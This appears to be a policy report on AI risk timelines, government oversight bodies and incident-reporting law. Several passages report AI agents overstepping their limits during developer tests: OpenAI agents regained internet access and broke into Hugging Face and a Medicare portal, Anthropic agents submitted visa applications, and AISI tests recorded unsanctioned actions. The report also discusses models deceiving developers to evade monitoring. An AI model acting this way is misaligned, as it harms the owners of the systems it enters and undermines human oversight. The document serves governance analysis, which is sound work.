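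Market access gives governments leverage over companies that sell something. Restricting it can't keep out open-weight models, because downloading them involves no sale. Nor does it automatically cover systems that a developer is still testing, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but importing countries could extend their conditions for market access to how a company runs its tests. Medicines regulators already inspect foreign factories before they allow imports. A military laboratory has no customers to lose, so limiting what it trains would still require an agreement between governments.

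## How soon severe risks could arrive

Governments take years to negotiate a treaty, and a new national agency needs time to hire staff and write rules. These efforts could come too late if severe risks arrive soon, and the six views disagree sharply about when they will arrive. People who expect change to take decades can let the first court cases guide the law, but that would be too slow if AI helps someone start an epidemic within a few years, as others expect. Nobody can measure the danger directly, so both sides argue from how fast AI's abilities are growing.

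### METR's task horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

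p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The task horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon. If β is 1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks up to a quarter as long as h.

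The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who already knows the work would be faster.

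The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and found that the rate depended heavily on the starting date. The last row below comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Calculation | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
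|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress seems to have sped up, but the measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, compared with 89 days for the newer set.

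By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves nearly everything, the horizon estimate depends on a few tasks whose lengths are uncertain. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already imprecise, at 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729.

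METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the result, which is the newest measurement, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so reaching it would take 2.9 doublings. Models would get there in the summer of 2027 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in November 2026 if it doubled every four. By this rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is slightly ahead of the faster rate, although METR used different tasks for the two models.

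Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the first gains after it, up to about 30 minutes, were relatively easy. This can't explain why growth stayed fast beyond that point.

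The growth rate is also more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The check could not rule out that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

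### Success at real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons for these activities also grew exponentially, but from very different levels.

The November update included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and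 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that this gap widened between June and October.

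The same company's figures look more impressive at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October were more successful on the longer tasks than agents in March had been on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Part of the gain may reflect changes in the work researchers gave the agents.

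How reliable AI must be depends on what someone wants to do with it. An employer who hands over the company's accounts needs the system to be right nearly every time, but a criminal trying to break into a hospital's network needs only one success and can run a cheap agent repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, thirty independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail the same task every time and failed attacks can alert defenders. Even so, misuse can become severe while AI is still too unreliable to replace many workers.

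### Could progress feed on itself?

Some people expect growth to become much faster, mainly because AI could take over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside study of this so far. The researchers examined training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

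METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reservations. METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

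Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Whether progress runs away depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose research now goes twice as fast as it used to, and doubling the speed again takes as much work as researchers once did in two years, so it now takes one year. If each later doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months, the one after takes three, and the whole series adds up to two years. But if each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes a year, and progress is exponential but never runs away.

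No published measurement settles which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), people supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

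Progress across the industry looks steadier than progress at Anthropic. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI and Epoch AI calculate the index differently, so these figures could fit either a small acceleration or none.

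### What the forecasts count as arrival

Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to the next century. Much of this spread comes from different definitions.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI matches the best programmers at an AI company in early 2027. The group has since revised its dates. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a record of accuracy, has one question about a "weakly general" system that passes tests in conversation, reading, mathematics and a video game, and a harder one that adds tests in programming and robotics. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). Respondents gave dates assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

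| Forecast | What AI has to do | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Program as well as the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | 2027 |
| Metaculus, easier question (July 2026) | Pass a set of mostly verbal tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question (July 2026) | Also pass tests in programming and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
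| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Be able to take over every occupation completely | 2116 |

AI Impacts asked the same group of researchers for forecasts about tasks and about occupations, and the two forecasts differ by 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks. Small changes in wording can therefore affect forecasts more than real disagreement about technology does.

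A system could attack a hospital or help with a pathogen long before it could do every office job, so these dates are not forecasts of disaster. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network while models still fell short of Epoch AI's employees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of possibilities instead of a date. Between now and 2030, progress could slow or level off, continue at about the same pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up its own development.

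For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts ranked global risks by likely severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Respondents thus saw AI as a problem for the next decade, but they separately ranked misinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth over two years, and AI contributes to both. The survey took place in 2025, before AI agents broke into outside companies during tests.

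### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of what AI can do in tests have mostly been too cautious. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by the following month she felt her software forecasts were "much too conservative" (*i underestimated ai capabilities again*, 2026). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. AISI expected its hardened network to withstand the models of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

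Early this year, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in the task horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the small share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and could not do so for much longer. METR's November figure still implies growth of ten times a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

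Forecasts of what AI would do in practice have been less accurate, overestimating progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100, though *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ considerably. However, thezvi considers AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario. Both judgments can be right, because an assistant that often fails can still save researchers a great deal of time.

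Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimate how quickly it would change what happens in practice. Which error matters more depends on the risk. Tests of cyberattack skills resemble real attacks fairly closely, so the underestimates are a reason to expect danger early. The overestimates are more relevant to jobs, where they are a reason to doubt the most dramatic dates.

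### The arithmetic of a four-year delay

If a government decided today to create an AI agency, parliament could take a year to pass the law, and the agency could take three more to hire experts, write rules and begin enforcing them. That would not be unusually slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its main duties will not start until December 2027.

Over four years, a measure that doubles every seven months grows about 116-fold (48/7 ≈ 6.9 doublings), while one that doubles every four months grows 4,096-fold (12 doublings).

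For a model that can do a 40-hour task today, the slower rate gives a horizon of 4,640 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The faster rate gives about 164,000 hours, or 82 working years. No one could time a person on a task that long, so it's unclear what the second number would mean.

These numbers assume that one growth rate holds for four years, so they are not a forecast. Growth may slow as training becomes more expensive, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Small differences in the rate also lead to large differences in the result, such as the 35-fold gap between 116 and 4,096. The horizon measures the length of certain technical tasks, and a model with a horizon 116 times as long is not 116 times as dangerous. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, and someone attacking a bank still faces its security team.

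The calculation is still useful for designing an agency. At either rate, a test or threshold written into law today would probably be out of date before the agency could enforce it. The law should therefore let the agency revise its tests and thresholds without a new vote. It could also give an existing body some of the agency's powers in the first year, so that work on the most urgent risks can begin before the whole institution is ready.

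### Risks by expected date

The table places each risk in the earliest period in which a substantial group of informed people thinks it could cause serious harm. Being in the five-year group doesn't mean the harm is more likely than not.

| Risk | Expected | Quality of evidence | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Present | Strong that it happens, weak on total losses | Growing press interest inflates the counts |
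| Sexual deepfakes | Present | Strong, though worldwide totals are rough | Bans on specific tools may be enough |
| Faulty automated decisions | Present | Strong for individual scandals, with no overall rate | Courts and data protection authorities can correct them |
| Delusions and dependence linked to chatbots | Present | Individual cases and untested allegations | Nobody knows how many users chatbots help |
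| Cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | Present | Good in simulations, poor on who used AI in real attacks | Most tests had no human defenders |
| Fewer first jobs | Present | Good on the decline, weak on AI's part in it | Remote work explains much of it |
| Large-scale political persuasion | Within about five years | Good for single conversations, none for repeated ones | The effects mostly fade within months |
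| Simultaneous failure of essential services after a cyberattack | Within about five years | Moderate, from rapid progress in tests | Defenders can use the same models |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Within about five years | Weak, with one large trial on outdated models | Materials and practical skill remain barriers |
| Permanent loss of control | Within about five years | Early steps observed, but no permanent case | People would notice problems before handing over much power |
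| Military escalation caused by AI | Within about five years | Weak, mostly reasoning from the speed of targeting | Human approval can prevent it |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | Within about thirty years, possibly ten | Weak, mostly scenarios | It needs AI far beyond today's |
| Widespread loss of skills | Within about thirty years | Weak, with one school experiment and some hiring data | People have learned new skills after earlier changes |
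| Gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state | Within about thirty years | An argument about mechanisms, with no direct measurement | Labour's share of American income has barely changed |

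## Whether governments can see what AI developers are doing

Evidence about the most severe risks is limited, partly because developers hold much of it. They know what an unreleased model did in its tests, and they can read the logs when an agent gets into a system it wasn't authorized to access. A government can find out either by having its own experts test a model before release or by having the developer report afterwards what went wrong.

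### What tests and reports miss

A test before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still controls who uses the model. But testers mostly find what they look for. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use brings attacks, purposes and behaviour that nobody anticipated.

Tests can also check the wrong things. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, gives an example in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story. Earlier tests of an agent that books flights checked only whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that test and still make a huge mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step it took. Testing at release is also too late for agents that cause trouble during development, as OpenAI's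 did at Hugging Face.

Reports can cover surprises of this kind, but only if someone notices the event, recognises it as an incident and passes it on. Automated monitoring does not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. The signs of a problem may also be split among the developer, the cloud company and the business that built a product on the model. Some harms leave no trace in the logs, and a developer will hear of them only if the injured person complains.

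A government therefore needs both. Reports tell testers what to look for next, and tests can reveal dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

### The British, American and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models but cannot compel developers to do anything. The American centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match the administration's new name for AI.

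Their budgets are very different. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, a little under $90 million. Sources disagree on the American budget. La Nación gives $10 million a year, while a commentary by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo gives $15 million. This probably explains why some comparisons put the British budget at eight times the American one, while others, such as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put it at almost six times.

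The United States spends far less on testing than Britain, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Even the higher American budget comes to only about $254,000 per American model, and it has to pay for salaries, computing power and the design of new tests. The centre doesn't need to examine every model, but the most capable ones are also the most expensive to test properly.

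AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that AISI's total staff is more than three times the size of CAISI's, though CAISI has some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. CAISI has had little stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been standing in since.

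The centre has better access to models than its budget would suggest. In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American laboratories were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

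The centre lacks influence. It appears to have tested one of the two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June, but Transformer found that its work made little difference to the decision. The same month, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. AISI has no more legal authority than the centre, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

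By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them write policy or promote the use of AI, so the total is a poor guide to how many could analyze a frontier model in depth. The Commission funds the office from its wider budget, so comparisons of spending are misleading.

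| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (almost $90 million) | $10 million or $15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125, with many other duties |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Legal powers cover models on the EU market |
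| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand information, access and changes, and impose fines |

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally begins by asking the developer for documents and information. If the answers are not enough, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the developer's programming interface or examine the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do this. A panel of scientists that suspects a model is dangerous can send the AI Office a formal alert.

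The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than a letter from AISI does.

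These powers are weakest during developers' own testing, where the incidents of 2026 began. They apply to models on the EU market, so the Commission would find it harder to demand the logs of an agent that a company was still testing in California. The Commission also has to know what to ask for. On 2 December it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps, which anyone can find in an app store or a search engine. But nobody outside a developer can see that a test environment has leaked, so the Commission would first need a tip, a whistleblower or a report.

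### What the American order and task force add

President Trump's June order, which lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models, also sets out how officials decide which models the scheme covers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and help officials choose the trusted partners that will receive it early.

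This lets testing draw on NSA expertise that CAISI could never afford to reproduce. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

The White House said on 3 August that the unpublished framework was final, but did not disclose the measurements or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Secrecy makes sense here because developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published benchmark, but secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch an error. It proposes having the methods assessed by federally funded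 research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is meant to coordinate all this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to report to the president, until about the beginning of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether the law should make AI laboratories notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

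By mid-October, before finishing its own report, the Force was telling laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He mentioned a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. The Force told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and fix the problem. But the Force is not a regulator, and Delo notes that no federal law or rule requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states do require reports.

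In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by early November, CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The change may get the centre more attention and perhaps more money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

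### Divided oversight in China

The Chinese government has more power over its AI developers than the American government has over its own, but no single Chinese agency is responsible for AI safety. According to Delo, the Cyberspace Administration shares oversight with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology and others. The Cyberspace Administration recently called for safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. China has rules on human-like chatbots, generative AI services and the labelling of synthetic content, and it issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

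Some of these agencies have authority over developers but lack the technical ability to judge a frontier model. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced model, let alone its internal logs. The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the Development and Reform Commission into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. These visits give the state some knowledge of what is coming, but the officials still need someone who can test what a company tells them.

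This is more urgent in China, where many leading models have open weights. Once the weights are released, a developer knows much less about how people use or modify the model. The Chinese company Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are working on a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones before release. Developers could publish green-zone models, release yellow-zone models in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back red-zone models until a review was complete.

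These gaps also weaken the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. An official in Washington or Beijing can't warn the other side about an escaped agent if the developer hasn't told anyone.

### What developers have to report

The word "incident" has no settled meaning. The AI Incident Database counts any alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system played a part, while the OECD counts only events that lead to actual harm. A vague definition is workable in a database, but in a law the definition determines who has to report.

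The EU's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if it causes harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other serious incident. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

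Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and most other leading developers have signed, sets the deadlines. They largely match those in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

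- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

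California defines a risk as "catastrophic" if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition.

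| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | As in California |

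The clause on deception is the most forward-looking part of the American laws, because it can require a report before anyone is hurt. But it is narrow: it doesn't cover deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the developer itself must judge whether the behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### The Medicare files

The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal opened the non-public files on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. None of the laws above applied to the portal, but the case shows what each would have required if it had applied.

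Article 73 would not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the health service kept running, and the agent destroyed nothing. The remaining ground for reporting would be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, including data protection. That would be hard to establish because the government's review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a report. An agent that opens another organisation's private files has breached that organisation's security, and OpenAI would have had five days to report the breach if it was serious, though a company could argue in good faith that it was not.

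California's law would not have required a report either. Its first category of reportable incidents covers people who tamper with a model, while here the model intruded on someone else. The second and third require serious harm. The fourth would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and opening the files is not enough by itself. The same reasoning applies to New York's law.

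The result depends heavily on what was in the files. The last column below covers the case where the agent had opened identifiable patient records.

| Definition | The case as it happened | With patient records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably counts, as near harm | Counts |
| OECD | Probably not an incident | Probably an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | Probably a report within 15 days |
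| EU code of practice | Open to argument | Probably a report within 5 days |
| California, SB 53 | No report | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act | No report | No report |

Even if an AI agent had opened thousands of medical records, that would not have been a critical safety incident under California or New York law, because nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Privacy law might require OpenAI or Medicare's administrators to act, but the officials responsible for frontier AI would have no right to a report.

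Reporting deadlines would not have solved the problem either. They generally run from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that checks its agents' logs once a quarter can take three months and still be on time. If the deadline had run from 18 June instead, even a 15-day limit would have expired on 3 July, 69 days before the Australian government heard about the incident. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to an office in California, and nobody would have been required to warn the Australian government.

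A better rule would cover the worrying part of the case, the model's entry into someone else's system without permission. It could require developers to report any such entry, even if no harm follows, and to tell the system's owner at the same time. It would also set a minimum standard for checking logs. This rule would have covered the Medicare files and probably the break-in at Hugging Face. Covering the visa applications would need slightly broader wording, since the agents used a public form.

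### A survey of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference tried to measure how well prepared governments are. Its writing group rated 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The top two grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the share of ratings in each area that earned one of those grades, and the indicators on which the most and the fewest countries earned them.

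| Area | Share with stable arrangements | Most countries | Fewest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting signs of risk (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
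| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and record-keeping (10) | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on permissions and deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem | 27% | Permissions and traceability for agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

In almost every area, countries do best at tasks a ministry can carry out with a document or a delegation, and worst at tasks that need engineers and regular contact with developers. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven have stable arrangements for the money and capacity to implement them. High-income countries did better overall, but the survey included only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, too few to say much about such countries in general.

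Because the survey scores published documents, it can give a country credit for a reporting procedure that nobody uses and give no credit for good work done in secret. It would almost entirely miss the NSA's classified benchmark, for example. The totals also give every country the same weight, although most frontier developers are in the United States and China. If those two governments can't find out what their developers are doing, excellent arrangements in the other 22 countries would do little to make up for it. The World Internet Conference itself warns against reading the results as a ranking or a judgment of any country.

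The survey is therefore better evidence of which systems are missing than of whether existing ones work. A government with a working system for reporting near misses would have little reason to hide it, since developers have to know where to send the reports.

### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

Companies object that testing and reporting take skilled people away from other work, including safety work. Writing the report takes little work, but keeping usable logs and having someone read them takes more. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to keep records of an agent's actions and permissions and of the decisions people made around it, because investigators need both to find the cause of an incident. A company that trains frontier models has the resources for this and needs most of it anyway to find its own faults. It could be a real burden for a small firm that builds a product on someone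 else's model, which is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on model developers.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection to reporting. A report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, so a government that collects such reports becomes a target for thieves. Detailed logs can also contain private conversations of users, who can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. California partly addresses these risks by exempting incident reports from its public records law and publishing anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Developers can also send a short warning immediately and the technical details later, through a secure channel. These risks don't justify keeping a case secret permanently, because other companies need to hear about it to learn from it once the developer has fixed the weakness.

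A duty to report may also tempt companies to stop looking for problems. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI scheme could similarly protect developers that report near misses promptly and punish those that conceal them. Developers should still have to compensate victims, or they could avoid lawsuits just by reporting quickly.

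The remaining worry is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. In AISI's July tests, seven models produced 19 unsanctioned actions in four days, and a large developer runs far more tests than that. Incidents are also hard to count, because a regulator could record an attack by hundreds of agents on one company as one incident or as hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsettled questions. With a budget of $10 million or $15 million, the American centre could not read everything that five laboratories might send.

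But most reports don't need an expert's attention on the day they arrive. NASA's scheme receives about 100,000 a year, and its analysts look for the urgent ones first. An AI regulator could ask developers to telephone within a day if a model enters someone else's system, and to send a monthly summary of unsanctioned actions that stayed inside a test. If three developers described the same new way of escaping a test in the same month, the regulator could warn the others before their agents found it.

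## Whether anyone could contain an AI emergency

Even if a government learns within a day that an AI agent is inside someone else's network, somebody still has to stop the agent. In an AI emergency, harm is spreading or about to start, and new rules would come too late. Someone has to notice the problem, and someone with authority has to order a shutdown. Companies and governments need to know whom to call. Engineers have to restore any services that failed, and investigators independent of the developer have to find the cause.

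Two events in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. In June, the US government issued an order against two Anthropic models that was so broad that every customer lost access to them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the two companies dealt with the attack almost entirely by themselves.

### From the first alert to the reports

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

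| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
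| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
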